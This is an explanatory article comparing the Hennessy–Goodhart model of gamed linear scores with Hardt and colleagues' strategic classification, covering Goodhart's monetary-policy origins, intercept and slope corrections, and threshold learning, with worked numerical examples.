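# Predicting how a score degrades under gaming: the Hennessy–Goodhart model and strategic classification compared

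## Goodhart's law and the two models that formalise it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it to control other people's behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while advising the Bank of England on monetary policy.

The law matters wherever an organisation scores people. A lender predicts default from a loan application, a school predicts exam results from an admissions form, and an email provider separates spam from ordinary mail. The organisation fits a score that predicts past cases well. Then the people behind new cases learn what raises the score, some of them change the inputs, and the score predicts worse. The one-sentence law leaves open how much worse, and whether anyone can correct for it. Two mathematical models offer answers. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law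 and Machine Learning*, study a score that predicts a number. Goodhart had stated the law almost half a century earlier. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a decision to accept or reject.

### A remark about British money

Around 1970 the Bank of England wanted to know whether it could predict how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, estimated equations for the demand for money and found them quite stable for a narrow measure, M1, and a broad one, M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits. As Goodhart recalled in a 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*, the Bank used the result as one argument for abolishing its direct controls on bank lending. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could use interest rates instead of the controls.

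The reform took effect in September 1971, and the equation for broad money failed within a couple of years. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper by Hacche, measured the failure. It fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten. In eight of them the error exceeded twice the equation's standard error, which should happen in about one quarter in twenty if the equation still holds. The M1 equation had errors that large in only two quarters.

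Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explained what the M3 equation had left out. Before 1971 a cartel of the main banks fixed both lending and deposit rates, so the gap between them stayed constant, and a regression on those years could not show what would happen if it changed. After the reform the banks competed for market share and narrowed the gap. At times deposit rates rose above lending rates, so customers could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. This swelled M3 but meant little for the real economy. Goodhart had warned in February 1971 that M3 would be misleading after the reform and that the Bank should give M1 more weight, but the Bank stayed with M3.

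Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the central bank's preferred indicator. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he joked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to the law. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The entry also credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

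The British episode is weak evidence for a law. The early 1970s also brought an oil shock and a property boom, and critics blamed the breakdown on lax monetary policy. It also seems that nobody was trying to raise M3, which rose as a by-product of banks seeking market share and their customers seeking an easy profit. The two later models cover a more direct case, in which people want to raise the score itself.

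### The Lucas critique and the word "structural"

A year after the Sydney conference, the American economist Robert Lucas published the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked, now called the Lucas critique. An equation estimated from past data summarises the decisions people made under the policies of the time. Because people take policy into account when they decide, a new policy changes their decisions and therefore the equation.

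The standard example is the Phillips curve. In British data from 1861 to 1957, wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if firms produce more during inflation only because they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods, permanently high inflation will stop reducing unemployment once firms expect it. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when no government had tried to exploit the relationship.

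Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions. An economist who knows what people want, and how much money and effort each option takes, can work out how they would behave under a policy that nobody has tried. This is the sense of "structural" in the subtitle of Hennessy and Goodhart's paper, "A Structural Perspective". They quote the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who defines a structural model as one "that is explicit about preferences, technology, and information sets". For a score, preferences are what people hope to get from it, technology is the money and effort it takes them to change an input, and information sets cover who knows the scoring rule and who knows how much money and effort those changes take.

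Goodhart regards his law as somewhat broader than the Lucas critique. The entry *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities who set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may overlook manipulation. Neither model covers that case, because both assume that the evaluator (whoever sets the scoring rule) wants the score to be accurate.

### A school that counts books

Hardt and colleagues begin with an example that fits both models. Children whose parents own many books do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books at home to predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many and leave them unread. The number of books is a feature, a measured input to the score, and the office uses it as a proxy for something it cannot observe directly. The families are the agents, the people whom the score describes and who can change its inputs.

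Suppose the school has records of past pupils whose parents didn't know that anyone would count their books. These data are clean, because nobody had a reason to manipulate them. A linear regression finds the straight line that best fits the records. It might predict an exam mark of 40 plus 0.2 for every book, which is 60 for a household with 100 books. If the school awards scholarship money in proportion to the predicted mark, each extra book earns any family a little more.

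A school that only admits or rejects applicants needs a classifier instead, such as "admit if the household has at least 100 books". Buying books now helps only families who are below the threshold and can afford to reach it. A family with 80 books buys 20 more, a family with 10 buys none because 90 more would cost too much, and a family with 150 buys none because it already qualifies.

In both cases the unread books raise the score without changing the child's later results, which counts as manipulation in both models. Parents who read the books to their children may change those results too, and neither model describes them.

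The order of moves also matters, because the school announces its rule before families decide what to buy. This makes it a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. If the school knows the price of books, it can work out which purchases each possible rule would provoke and take them into account when choosing a rule. A school could instead refit its line every year to last year's applications. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, show that repeated refitting can settle on a rule that looks optimal on the data it produces, even though another rule would have predicted better once agents had responded to that rule.

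### What each paper does

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the evaluator, called the statistician, fits a linear regression to clean data on one group of agents and applies it to a second group, who have manipulated their features. Each agent in the second group maximises its prediction minus the cost of manipulation. A statistician who ignores this will predict too high, by an amount that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. They derive formulas for the bias and a correction for it. If the cost of manipulation depends on the absolute size of the change, the statistician lowers the intercept (the 40 in the school's formula). If it depends on the change as a share of the true value, the statistician lowers the slopes (the 0.2). The corrected rule gives manipulated features the same predictions that the original regression gives true ones. Agents still manipulate their features and bear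 the cost, even though the statistician has already adjusted for it.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the evaluator is called "Jury" and the agent "Contestant". Jury sees correctly labelled examples and publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting. Contestant can then change its features, at a cost both players know, and weighs that cost against the benefit of a favourable decision. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original features as often as possible. The benchmark is the highest accuracy any published rule can reach once agents have responded, which may be lower than the accuracy possible without gaming. For a family of cost functions called separable, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to this benchmark. For general cost functions, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless many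 problems that computer scientists believe intractable can also be solved efficiently.

The two papers come from economics and computer science, but each offers both a structural model and a Stackelberg game. Hennessy and Goodhart describe their statistician as a Stackelberg leader, and Hardt and colleagues specify what each side wants, what manipulation costs and who knows what, which is enough to make their model structural. Hennessy and Goodhart distinguish their work from strategic classification by the type of outcome, which is continuous rather than pass–fail, and by the range of cost functions.

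The leaders in the two models also have different aims. In strategic classification, Jury chooses the rule that does best on its own objective after Contestant responds, as in a textbook Stackelberg game. In the Hennessy–Goodhart model, the statistician looks for a rule that reproduces the clean-data predictions exactly. This difference may hardly matter when exact reproduction is possible, but when it isn't, the statistician's aim gives no guidance and the evaluator has to decide which errors it would rather make.

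### Miscalibration and information loss

Whether exact reproduction is possible depends on how the gaming has damaged the score. Suppose every family in the school example adds 50 unread books. Every prediction rises by 10 marks, and the school can put this right by subtracting 10. Or suppose every family inflates its count by half. The school can then shrink the value of each book, though it has to allow for the fact that families will buy fewer books once each one counts for less. Damage of this kind is miscalibration: a shift or a re-scaling repairs it. (With several features, each may need a re-scaling of its own.)

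Now suppose that some families add 100 books and others add none, and that the school cannot tell which are which. Two households each report 120 books. One owns 120 and the other owns 20, so the clean-data line would predict 64 for the first and 44 for the second if the school knew the true counts. If the two kinds of family are equally common, the school's best prediction is 54 for both, which is 10 marks out each time. This error comes from information loss, because the two households now report the same number and no adjustment to the formula can separate them.

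The average error is 10 marks in both the first case, where every family added 50 books, and the last. An evaluator who tracks only average error therefore cannot tell whether one subtraction would correct the scores or whether they can't be corrected by arithmetic at all. It helps to look at the direction of the errors and at whether the score still ranks people correctly.

Cut-offs can fail in the same two ways. If every family can afford the same number of extra books, the school can raise its cut-off by that number and admit the same children as before. If some can afford more than others, no single increase will offset the extra books for every family. Hennessy and Goodhart's main results concern agents who all face the same costs, so correcting the intercept or slope is enough. They note that in a related model by the economists Frankel and Kartik, differences between agents prevent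 the evaluator from eliminating the bias.

Some failures attributed to Goodhart's law involve no gaming. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The two models belong to the adversarial kind, in which agents pursuing their own goals cause the breakdown. In the regressional kind, an evaluator who picks the top scorers on a noisy measure also picks the luckiest, so they turn out to be worse than their scores even if everyone was honest.

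Forecasting how much a score will degrade because of gaming starts with specifying the rule, because a numerical score and a pass mark give different people a reason to game them. The forecaster then chooses a cost function for manipulation and accounts for some agents being able to manipulate more easily than others, since these differences largely determine whether the damage can be repaired. The forecaster also specifies the evaluator's objective, which may be accuracy alone or accuracy weighed against the costs agents incur by gaming. Finally, the forecast needs to be tested on agents who have faced the rule. Clean data cannot provide this test because they come from people who had no reason to manipulate and so contain no information about manipulation costs.

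## Modelling a continuous score: Hennessy and Goodhart

Hennessy and Goodhart call the agents behind the clean data the historical cohort and the agents who face the score the future cohort. In both, the same equation links outcomes to features:

y = Xβ + ε

Here y lists the agents' outcomes, X is a table with one row of true features per agent, β holds the true weight of each feature, and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and the same variance for everyone. The equation omits manipulation because manipulation does not change outcomes.

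The evaluator sees both y and X for the historical cohort, but for the future cohort sees only the reported features x̃ = x + a, where a is the amount of manipulation. The model therefore depends on finding a cohort whose features have not been manipulated. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024), a follow-up on lending, uses clean data from past borrowers whose records played no part in setting their interest rates. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests using data from before a score came into use, or from a different policy under which nobody gained from a higher score.

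### Fitting the clean data with Ridge or Lasso

Ordinary least squares chooses the intercept and slopes that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. With many features and few records, some of those slopes fit noise, and the rule predicts new cases badly. Penalised regression reduces this overfitting by adding a charge for large slopes to the sum of squared errors. The two standard charges are:

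- Ridge: λ Σ βⱼ²
- Lasso: λ Σ |βⱼ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not apply to the intercept. Ridge shrinks every slope towards zero, the largest ones most, but rarely makes any exactly zero. Lasso sets some slopes to exactly zero and so drops those features. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), Robert Tibshirani's original Lasso paper found that Lasso does better when a few slopes are large and most are near zero, and that Ridge does better when all are small but none is zero.

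Ridge and Lasso can also be written with a limit t on the size of the slopes. Ridge minimises squared error subject to Σβⱼ² ≤ t, and Lasso minimises it subject to Σ|βⱼ| ≤ t. A larger penalty weight λ corresponds to a smaller t. The limit t also measures how much gaming a rule will provoke, but the evaluator in the model does not adjust λ to discourage gaming. A Bayesian evaluator derives λ from prior beliefs about the slopes, and any other evaluator picks the λ that predicts best.

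### The three equilibrium conditions

Let β̂ stand for the coefficients fitted to clean data and β̃ for the coefficients the evaluator posts. The posted rule predicts β̃₀ + Σβ̃ⱼx̃ⱼ. An equilibrium meets three conditions:

1. Each agent chooses the manipulation that maximises its prediction minus its cost, β̃₀ + Σβ̃ⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − ΣCⱼ(xⱼ, aⱼ).
2. The posted rule is manipulation-proof: β̃₀ + Σβ̃ⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) = β̂₀ + Σβ̂ⱼxⱼ.
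3. The coefficients β̂ minimise the penalised squared error on the clean data.

The second condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible set of true features. A rule that is right on average but overrates some agents and underrates others would fail it. The first condition assumes that raising a prediction by one point is worth the same to every agent, whatever their score, and it measures costs in those points.

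### Costs that depend on the absolute size of a change

Suppose changing a feature by an amount a costs (c/γ)|a|^γ, with c > 0 and γ > 1. The parameter c scales the cost, and γ sets how steeply it rises as the change gets larger. At γ = 2 the cost is quadratic, so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

An agent facing a positive slope β gains β from each extra unit of the feature. The next unit costs c·a^(γ−1), which rises with a. The agent stops where the two are equal:

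a = (β/c)^(1/(γ−1))

If the slope is negative, the agent lowers the feature by the amount the same formula gives for the slope's absolute value. At γ = 2 the change is β/c. The formula doesn't include the agent's true feature or the intercept, so everyone makes the same change.

If c is 0.004, every family at the school that awards 0.2 marks per book buys 0.2/0.004 = 50 books. This raises the predicted mark by 10 and costs the family the equivalent of 5 marks.

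A naive evaluator posts the clean-data coefficients unchanged. Each feature then adds its slope times its change to every prediction. The sum over features is the Goodhart bias:

Goodhart bias = Σ (1/cⱼ)^(1/(γ−1)) |β̂ⱼ|^(γ/(γ−1))

The bias is never negative, because agents raise the features that help them and lower those that hurt them. Each agent's gaming cost is the bias divided by γ, or half the bias when costs are quadratic.

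If two features have slopes 2 and 1, and both have quadratic costs with c = 4, agents raise the first feature by 2/4 = 0.5 and the second by 1/4 = 0.25. Each agent's prediction rises by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, at a total cost of 0.625. If the clean-data rule was right on average, its mean squared error goes up by 1.25², or about 1.56. Because every prediction rises by the same amount, the ranking of agents stays the same, and an evaluator who uses the score only to rank people is unaffected. An evaluator who pays people in proportion to the score overpays everyone by the same amount.

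#### The link to Ridge and Lasso

With quadratic costs and the same c for every feature, the bias is Σβ̂ⱼ²/c. Ridge limits the numerator to at most t, so the bias is exactly t/c when the rule reaches that limit. Halving both slopes in the example would cut the bias to a quarter, from 1.25 to about 0.31.

As γ grows without limit, the exponent on |β̂ⱼ| approaches 1, the exponent on 1/cⱼ approaches 0, and the bias approaches Σ|β̂ⱼ|, the quantity that Lasso limits. In this limit, changing a feature by less than one unit costs almost nothing, while changing it by more than one unit is prohibitively expensive. Agents therefore move every feature with a nonzero slope by one unit. In the example, the bias becomes 2 + 1 = 3. Their spending falls towards zero because it equals the bias divided by γ, so low spending on manipulation isn't evidence that a score is accurate.

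A similar penalty arises in research on attacks against machine learning. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, fit a regression against an opponent who can move each feature by up to δ to make each prediction as wrong as possible. The opponent adds δΣ|βⱼ| to the size of every error. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the resulting slopes were almost indistinguishable from Lasso's.

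The two problems need different remedies, though. Ribeiro and colleagues' opponent pushes a prediction up when it is too high and down when it is too low. No single shift can offset both, so smaller slopes are the natural defence. Hennessy and Goodhart's agents all push their predictions up by the same amount, so the evaluator can subtract that amount.

#### Correcting the intercept

The manipulation-proof rule keeps the clean-data slopes and lowers the intercept by the bias:

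β̃₀ = β̂₀ − Σ (1/cⱼ)^(1/(γ−1)) |β̂ⱼ|^(γ/(γ−1))

In the example the evaluator subtracts 1.25, and every prediction returns to its clean-data value. Agents still manipulate and pay 0.625 each, because one who stopped would save that cost but lose 1.25. (Hennessy and Goodhart also show that an evaluator who counted these costs would use a heavier penalty, and that averaging several models can lower them.)

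Shrinking the slopes also reduces the bias, but it is a poor substitute. Kaur and colleagues study evaluators who can only drop features from an established scoring system or shrink its slopes with ridge regression. Their main case is Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. The agents face the problem above, with quadratic absolute costs. The evaluator fits the rule to clean data, so its intercept doesn't account for manipulation. Kaur and colleagues prove that this leaves some error that no choice of features or penalty can remove, and that this error is at most the square of the Goodhart bias under ordinary least-squares slopes.

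For slopes of 2 and 1 and c = 4, that ceiling is about 1.56. If the two features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, an evaluator who only shrinks the slopes does best by multiplying both by about 0.74, which lowers the extra mean squared error from 1.56 to about 0.81. Subtracting 1.25 from the intercept instead lowers it to zero. Ridge can reach 0.81 only because both features are equally hard to manipulate. When some features are easier to manipulate, the evaluator would want to shrink their slopes more, but Ridge applies the same λ to every feature.

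The intercept correction relies on each point of prediction being worth the same to everyone. Gamba and Hennessy drop this assumption. Their lender sets an interest rate that falls as the predicted chance of repayment rises, and it falls fastest for the borrowers who look riskiest. In their logit and probit models, the standard ones for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, borrowers with worse true features therefore manipulate more. A lower intercept makes everyone look riskier, which gives everyone more reason to manipulate. Gamba and Hennessy still find that if a lender posts the clean-data model and refits it after borrowers respond, the intercept, the slope or both come out lower, unless the clean slope was zero. But the lender can't get the correction directly from the clean slopes, as Hennessy and Goodhart's evaluator can.

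### Costs that depend on the relative size of a change

Adding £1 million to reported earnings is a small exaggeration for a large company and an enormous one for a small company. For cases such as financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a cost that depends on the change as a share of the true value:

C = (c/γ) |a/x|^γ x

All true features must be positive. As before, setting the gain from a little more manipulation equal to its cost gives a = (β/c)^(1/(γ−1))·x for a positive slope. At γ = 2, every agent inflates the feature by the same proportion, β/c. The proportion is the same for all agents because of the final x in the cost formula, which makes a 10% exaggeration twice as expensive for a company twice the size. Without that factor, the proportion would rise with x, and reported features would no longer be a fixed multiple of true ones.

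Under a naive rule at γ = 2, a feature with slope β̂ contributes (β̂ + β̂²/c)x to the prediction when it should contribute β̂x. The bias is now larger for agents with larger features, and a lower intercept cannot remove it. The evaluator instead needs a posted slope β̃ that has the right effect after agents respond:

β̂ = β̃ + β̃²/c

Let c = 8, and suppose the clean-data slope on earnings is 2.5. The evaluator posts a slope of 2. Companies inflate earnings by 2/8, or 25%, so each unit of true earnings contributes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 to the prediction.

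A second feature, debt, has a clean-data slope of −1.5. The evaluator posts −2. Companies conceal 25% of their debt, so each unit of true debt contributes −2 × 0.75 = −1.5. Both posted slopes are lower than the clean ones, as Hennessy and Goodhart state in general, but for a negative slope "lower" means further from zero. The evaluator has to penalise reported debt more heavily because companies report less of it. Ridge and Lasso would move this slope towards zero, which is the wrong direction.

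Two companies show what happens to rankings. Company A has earnings of 4 and debt of 4, and company B has earnings of 2 and debt of 0.5.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from true features | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Naive rule: reported earnings, debt | 5.25, 3.25 | 2.63, 0.41 |
| Naive rule: prediction | 8.25 | 5.95 |
| Corrected rule: reported earnings, debt | 5.00, 3.00 | 2.50, 0.38 |
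| Corrected rule: prediction | 4.00 | 4.25 |

B should score slightly higher than A, but the naive rule gives A a much higher score because A has more earnings to inflate and more debt to hide. This reversal could not occur if costs were absolute.

#### When no correction exists

For some negative clean slopes, no posted slope can correct for gaming. With c = 8, a posted slope of −4 leads companies to hide half their debt, so each unit of true debt contributes −2 to the score. A slope harsher than −4 is less effective, because companies hide debt faster than the penalty on the remainder rises. At −5 they hide 62.5% and the contribution weakens to −1.88, and at −8 they hide everything. No posted slope can therefore reproduce a clean slope below −2. The general limit at γ = 2 is −c/4, so the evaluator can preserve fewer negative slopes when c is lower and manipulation is easier.

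Other slopes have two corrections. For −1.5, a posted slope of −6 also solves the equation. Its predictions are equally accurate, but companies hide 75% of their debt, three times as much as under the other solution. For 2.5, the second solution is −10, which would require companies to report negative earnings. In both cases, the solution closer to zero is the sensible choice.

An evaluator who knows nothing about costs may still find the right slope by refitting. Suppose the evaluator posts a slope of 2.5, refits by ordinary least squares to the inflated earnings, posts the new slope and repeats. The slope moves to 1.90, then 2.02, then 2.00. The slope on debt also settles, at −2. For a clean slope of −2.5, which lies beyond the limit, refitting gives −3.6, −4.6, −5.9 and then −9.3, by which point companies would want to report negative debt. A negative weight that keeps growing each time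 an evaluator retrains a score is therefore a warning that agents can hide the feature too easily for the score to give it the same weight as in the clean data.

### A general algorithm

These formulas require a known cost function with a convenient shape. Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a procedure that needs the cost function but no formula for the correction:

1. Take a candidate set of coefficients.
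2. Work out how each agent in the clean training data would have manipulated its features if it had faced those coefficients, and replace its true features with the manipulated ones.
3. Calculate the squared error of the candidate's predictions on the altered data, and add the penalty.
4. Repeat for other candidates and post the one with the lowest total.

Step 2 recalculates the manipulation for each candidate rule, whereas ordinary retraining treats the latest manipulation as fixed. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses the same idea with quadratic absolute costs that can differ between people.

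With absolute costs and equal agents, the algorithm gives exactly the intercept correction. Each candidate model's imputed manipulation adds a constant to all its predictions. The penalty applies only to slopes, so the intercept can absorb that constant without increasing the penalty. This leaves the original regression on clean data, so the slopes don't change.

For relative costs, Hennessy and Goodhart present the algorithm as leading back to their slope correction. If there is no penalty, it gives exactly that correction, but with a penalty the two generally differ, which their paper does not mention. They differ because the slope correction starts from a regression that penalises β̂, the slope on true features, while the algorithm as they write it penalises β̃, the posted slope, and under relative costs the two slopes differ.

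A small example shows the size of the gap. It has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and c = 8. The ordinary least-squares slopes are 3 and −1.8. A Ridge penalty of 0.2 per record shrinks them to 2.5 and −1.5.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge slope on clean data | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| Slope correction: posted slope | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Algorithm: posted slope | 2.15 | −1.59 |
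| Algorithm: resulting slope on true features | 2.72 | −1.27 |

The algorithm shrinks the positive slope too little and the negative slope too much. A positive posted slope is smaller in magnitude than the slope it produces on true features, so it is penalised less, and the reverse holds for a negative slope. Changing λ cannot fix both errors, because the positive slope would need a penalty of 0.375 and the negative slope a penalty of 0.075. The evaluator can avoid the problem by applying the penalty to β̃ + β̃²/c, or by fitting the clean data and then converting the slopes.

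The algorithm has an advantage when no exact correction exists. For a clean slope of −2.5, the correction formula has no solution, but the algorithm without a penalty posts −4. This gives a slope of −2 on true features, which is as close to −2.5 as any posted slope can get.

### Why cross-validation misses the bias

Evaluators usually check a rule by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, ten parts, fit the rule to nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. They often choose λ this way too. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this procedure fails to detect Goodhart bias. The part held out for testing is as free of manipulation as the rest, so for the rule with slopes 2 and 1, cross-validation would give the noise variance plus a little estimation error and leave out the extra 1.56 that manipulation adds. More records would make the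 estimate more precise but would not correct this omission.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) distinguish two reasons for fitting the training sample less closely. Ridge and Lasso do so to predict better in other samples from the same population, while a method that anticipates manipulation does so to predict better once people respond to the rule.

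The difference can be very large. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, Björkegren and colleagues fitted ordinary least squares to three features, and the most predictive feature was also the easiest to manipulate. The mean squared error was 0.25 on the training data and about 4,198 after agents responded. They chose the numbers to make the damage severe. Half of the simulated agents could manipulate features ten times as easily as the rest, so correcting the intercept would not have removed all of the added error.

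Cross-validation can also favour the wrong rule when the damage is small. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare rules that predict Kenyans' incomes from their phone use. They used manipulation costs they had measured in an experiment to predict each rule's typical error. If the formula stayed secret, the predicted error was $3.57 for a Lasso rule and $3.58 for a rule that anticipated manipulation. If people knew the formula, the predicted errors were $3.88 and $3.59. An evaluator who looked only at unmanipulated behaviour would have chosen the Lasso rule because its error was one cent lower, even though its predicted error was 29 cents higher than the other rule's when people knew the formula.

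An evaluator can repair cross-validation by simulating manipulation in the held-out data as well. The test then measures how well the rule would do if the assumed costs were right, but it cannot show whether they are. Suppose the evaluator in the first example believes that c is 4 when it is 2. The true bias is 2.5, the evaluator subtracts 1.25, and every prediction remains 1.25 too high. The repaired test would find no bias, because the evaluator used the same mistaken cost to calculate the correction and to simulate the test data.

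## Modelling a pass–fail decision: strategic classification

A pass mark gives only the people just below it a reason to manipulate, unlike Hennessy and Goodhart's linear score. To predict how a pass mark degrades, an evaluator needs to know which people would find passing worth the effort of reaching the mark, and how many of them are unqualified.

### The game and its payoffs

Hardt and colleagues start with a population X of possible features and a distribution D that says how common each is. A target classifier h gives each agent its correct label, +1 if qualified and −1 if not. A cost function c(x, y) gives the cost of moving from true features x to reported features y. The evaluator then publishes a rule f, which labels every possible report +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The agents respond with a function Δ that turns true features x into a report Δ(x). The payoffs are:

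- Evaluator: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]
- Agents: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

The evaluator's payoff is the share of agents it labels correctly, where the correct label depends on an agent's original features. The agents' payoff is an average over the population, but one agent's move doesn't affect another's result, so each agent can do what is best for itself.

An agent who does not move and fails gets −1, and an agent who passes gets +1 minus its costs, so passing is worth 2. An agent whom the rule would reject moves only if some accepted report costs less than 2 to reach. It chooses the cheapest one, because all accepted reports earn the same +1. Agents who already pass stay where they are. The 2 only sets the units, so if passing is worth £500, a cost of 1 stands for £250. An agent's reach is how far it can move before the cost gets to 2.

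Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that gaming by qualified agents does not reduce accuracy. If a qualified agent manipulates its way to acceptance, the decision is still correct. Gaming causes errors when unqualified agents use it to get accepted.

### A cutoff on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose agents have a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 10. An agent is qualified if x is at least 6. Raising x costs 1 per unit, so every agent has a reach of 2.

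On clean data, a cutoff at 6 makes no errors. Once the evaluator publishes it, all agents between 4 and 6 move up to exactly 6 and pass. They make up 20% of the population and none of them is qualified, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

With a cutoff at 8, every decision is correct again. Agents between 6 and 8 move up and pass, agents above 8 pass without moving, and agents below 6 do not move because reaching 8 would cost too much. But half of the qualified agents must now move to pass, at an average cost of 1. The average cost over all qualified agents, 0.5 here, is the social burden of the rule. A cutoff at 7 would wrongly accept agents between 5 and 6, and a cutoff at 9 would wrongly reject agents between 6 and 7. Either cutoff would give an error rate of 10%.

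The damage to an uncorrected cutoff depends on how many agents are just below it. If only 3% of agents had true values between 4 and 6, the cutoff at 6 would misclassify 3% of agents. An evaluator with clean data and a good estimate of reach can therefore forecast the damage by counting the agents within reach of the cutoff.

Manipulation also leaves a pattern in the reports. With the cutoff at 8, nobody reports a value between 6 and 8, and a fifth of the population reports exactly 8. Researchers can look for this bunching in real data.

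### The same population under a linear score

A constant cost per unit no longer works if the evaluator wants to predict x itself and rewards agents in proportion to the prediction, with a slope of 1. An agent whose cost was below 1 per unit would raise its feature without limit, and one whose cost was above 1 would not move at all. Hennessy and Goodhart's model avoids this problem because the cost per unit rises with the size of the change. With a quadratic cost and c = 0.5, every agent raises its feature by 1/0.5 = 2 units, at a total cost of 1.

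| | Cutoff at 6 | Cutoff at 8 | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values of agents who move | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| Share of agents who move | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Size of move | up to 2 | up to 2 | 2 |
| Reported values | gap from 4 to 6, spike at 6 | gap from 6 to 8, spike at 8 | even spread from 2 to 12 |
| Errors | 20% wrongly accepted | none | every prediction 2 too high |

The evaluator corrects for gaming by raising the cutoff by 2 in the strategic classification model and lowering the linear score's intercept by 2 in the Hennessy–Goodhart model. The corrected linear score recovers each agent's true x, while the corrected cutoff shows only whether x is above or below 6. The linear score's bias would also be 2 for any population distribution, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the distribution to correct it.

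Whether everyone moves or only a few do depends on how the agents' reward varies with the score, not on whether the outcome is continuous or pass–fail. This is clear from the forerunner of Hardt and colleagues' model, which Brückner and Scheffer (2011) designed for spam filters in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The filter commits to a rule, and senders then alter their emails, incurring a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

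In one version, a sender's loss is proportional to the filter's spam score, even though the filter only blocks or delivers each message. If senders care equally about every message, they shift every message by the same amount, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. In another version, the loss levels off once a message looks safe, so senders have little reason to alter ordinary email. At the lowest penalty for manipulation that Brückner and Scheffer report for this version, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per ordinary message.

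### Separable costs and the single threshold

Choosing one cutoff on one feature is easy. With fifteen features there are vastly many possible rules, and each provokes a different response. Hardt and colleagues show that the choice becomes easy again if the cost is separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function. A household with 50 books that wants to look like a household with 100 pays the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. Hardt and colleagues also require every value of c₁ to also be a value of c₂, which guarantees that each agent has an option that costs nothing.

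Take any rule, and let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the reports it accepts. An agent passes if it can reach some accepted report for less than 2. The cheapest accepted report is the same for everyone, because an agent's own features enter the cost only through c₁(x), which it cannot change. So an agent passes exactly when

c₁(x) > s − 2

The rest of the rule doesn't affect which agents are accepted, so the evaluator can replace the whole rule with "accept if c₂(y) is at least s". The evaluator then has to choose only one number, s, however many features there are.

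The drawback of this simplicity is that two agents with the same c₁ get the same decision under every possible rule. Suppose a school records both books and board games, which cost the same, and only books predict success. Under a linear separable cost, reducing one feature offsets the cost of increasing another. A family with 10 books and 60 games can present itself as one with 60 books and 10 games at no net cost, as if it had sold the games to buy the books. No published rule can separate the two families, so information is lost even though every agent faces the same cost function.

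### Learning the threshold from examples

In practice the evaluator doesn't know h or D. Hardt and colleagues give it the cost function and a sample of n agents with their true features and correct labels, which amounts to clean data. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate c₁ for each agent in the sample.
2. For each agent, take as a candidate threshold the largest value of c₂ between c₁ and c₁ + 2. Add one more candidate that accepts nobody.
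3. For each candidate s, work out which agents in the sample would pass after gaming (those with c₁ of at least s − 2), and count the wrong decisions.
4. Publish "accept if c₂ is at least s", using the candidate with the fewest wrong decisions.

Like Hennessy and Goodhart's general algorithm, this one tests each candidate rule on clean data after simulating how agents would respond to it. The candidates in step 2 are enough because the number of errors changes only when some agent in the sample switches between passing and failing.

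Suppose the evaluator on the 0–10 scale has four records, with unqualified agents at 3 and 5 and qualified agents at 7 and 9. The candidate cutoffs of 5, 7, 9 and 10 (the top of the scale) produce 2, 1, 0 and 1 errors on these records, and accepting nobody produces 2, so the evaluator publishes a cutoff of 9. In the whole population, this cutoff wrongly rejects the 10% of agents between 6 and 7. With 100 records, the lowest qualified agent in the sample would typically be at about 6.1, which would put the cutoff at about 8.1 and the error at about 1%.

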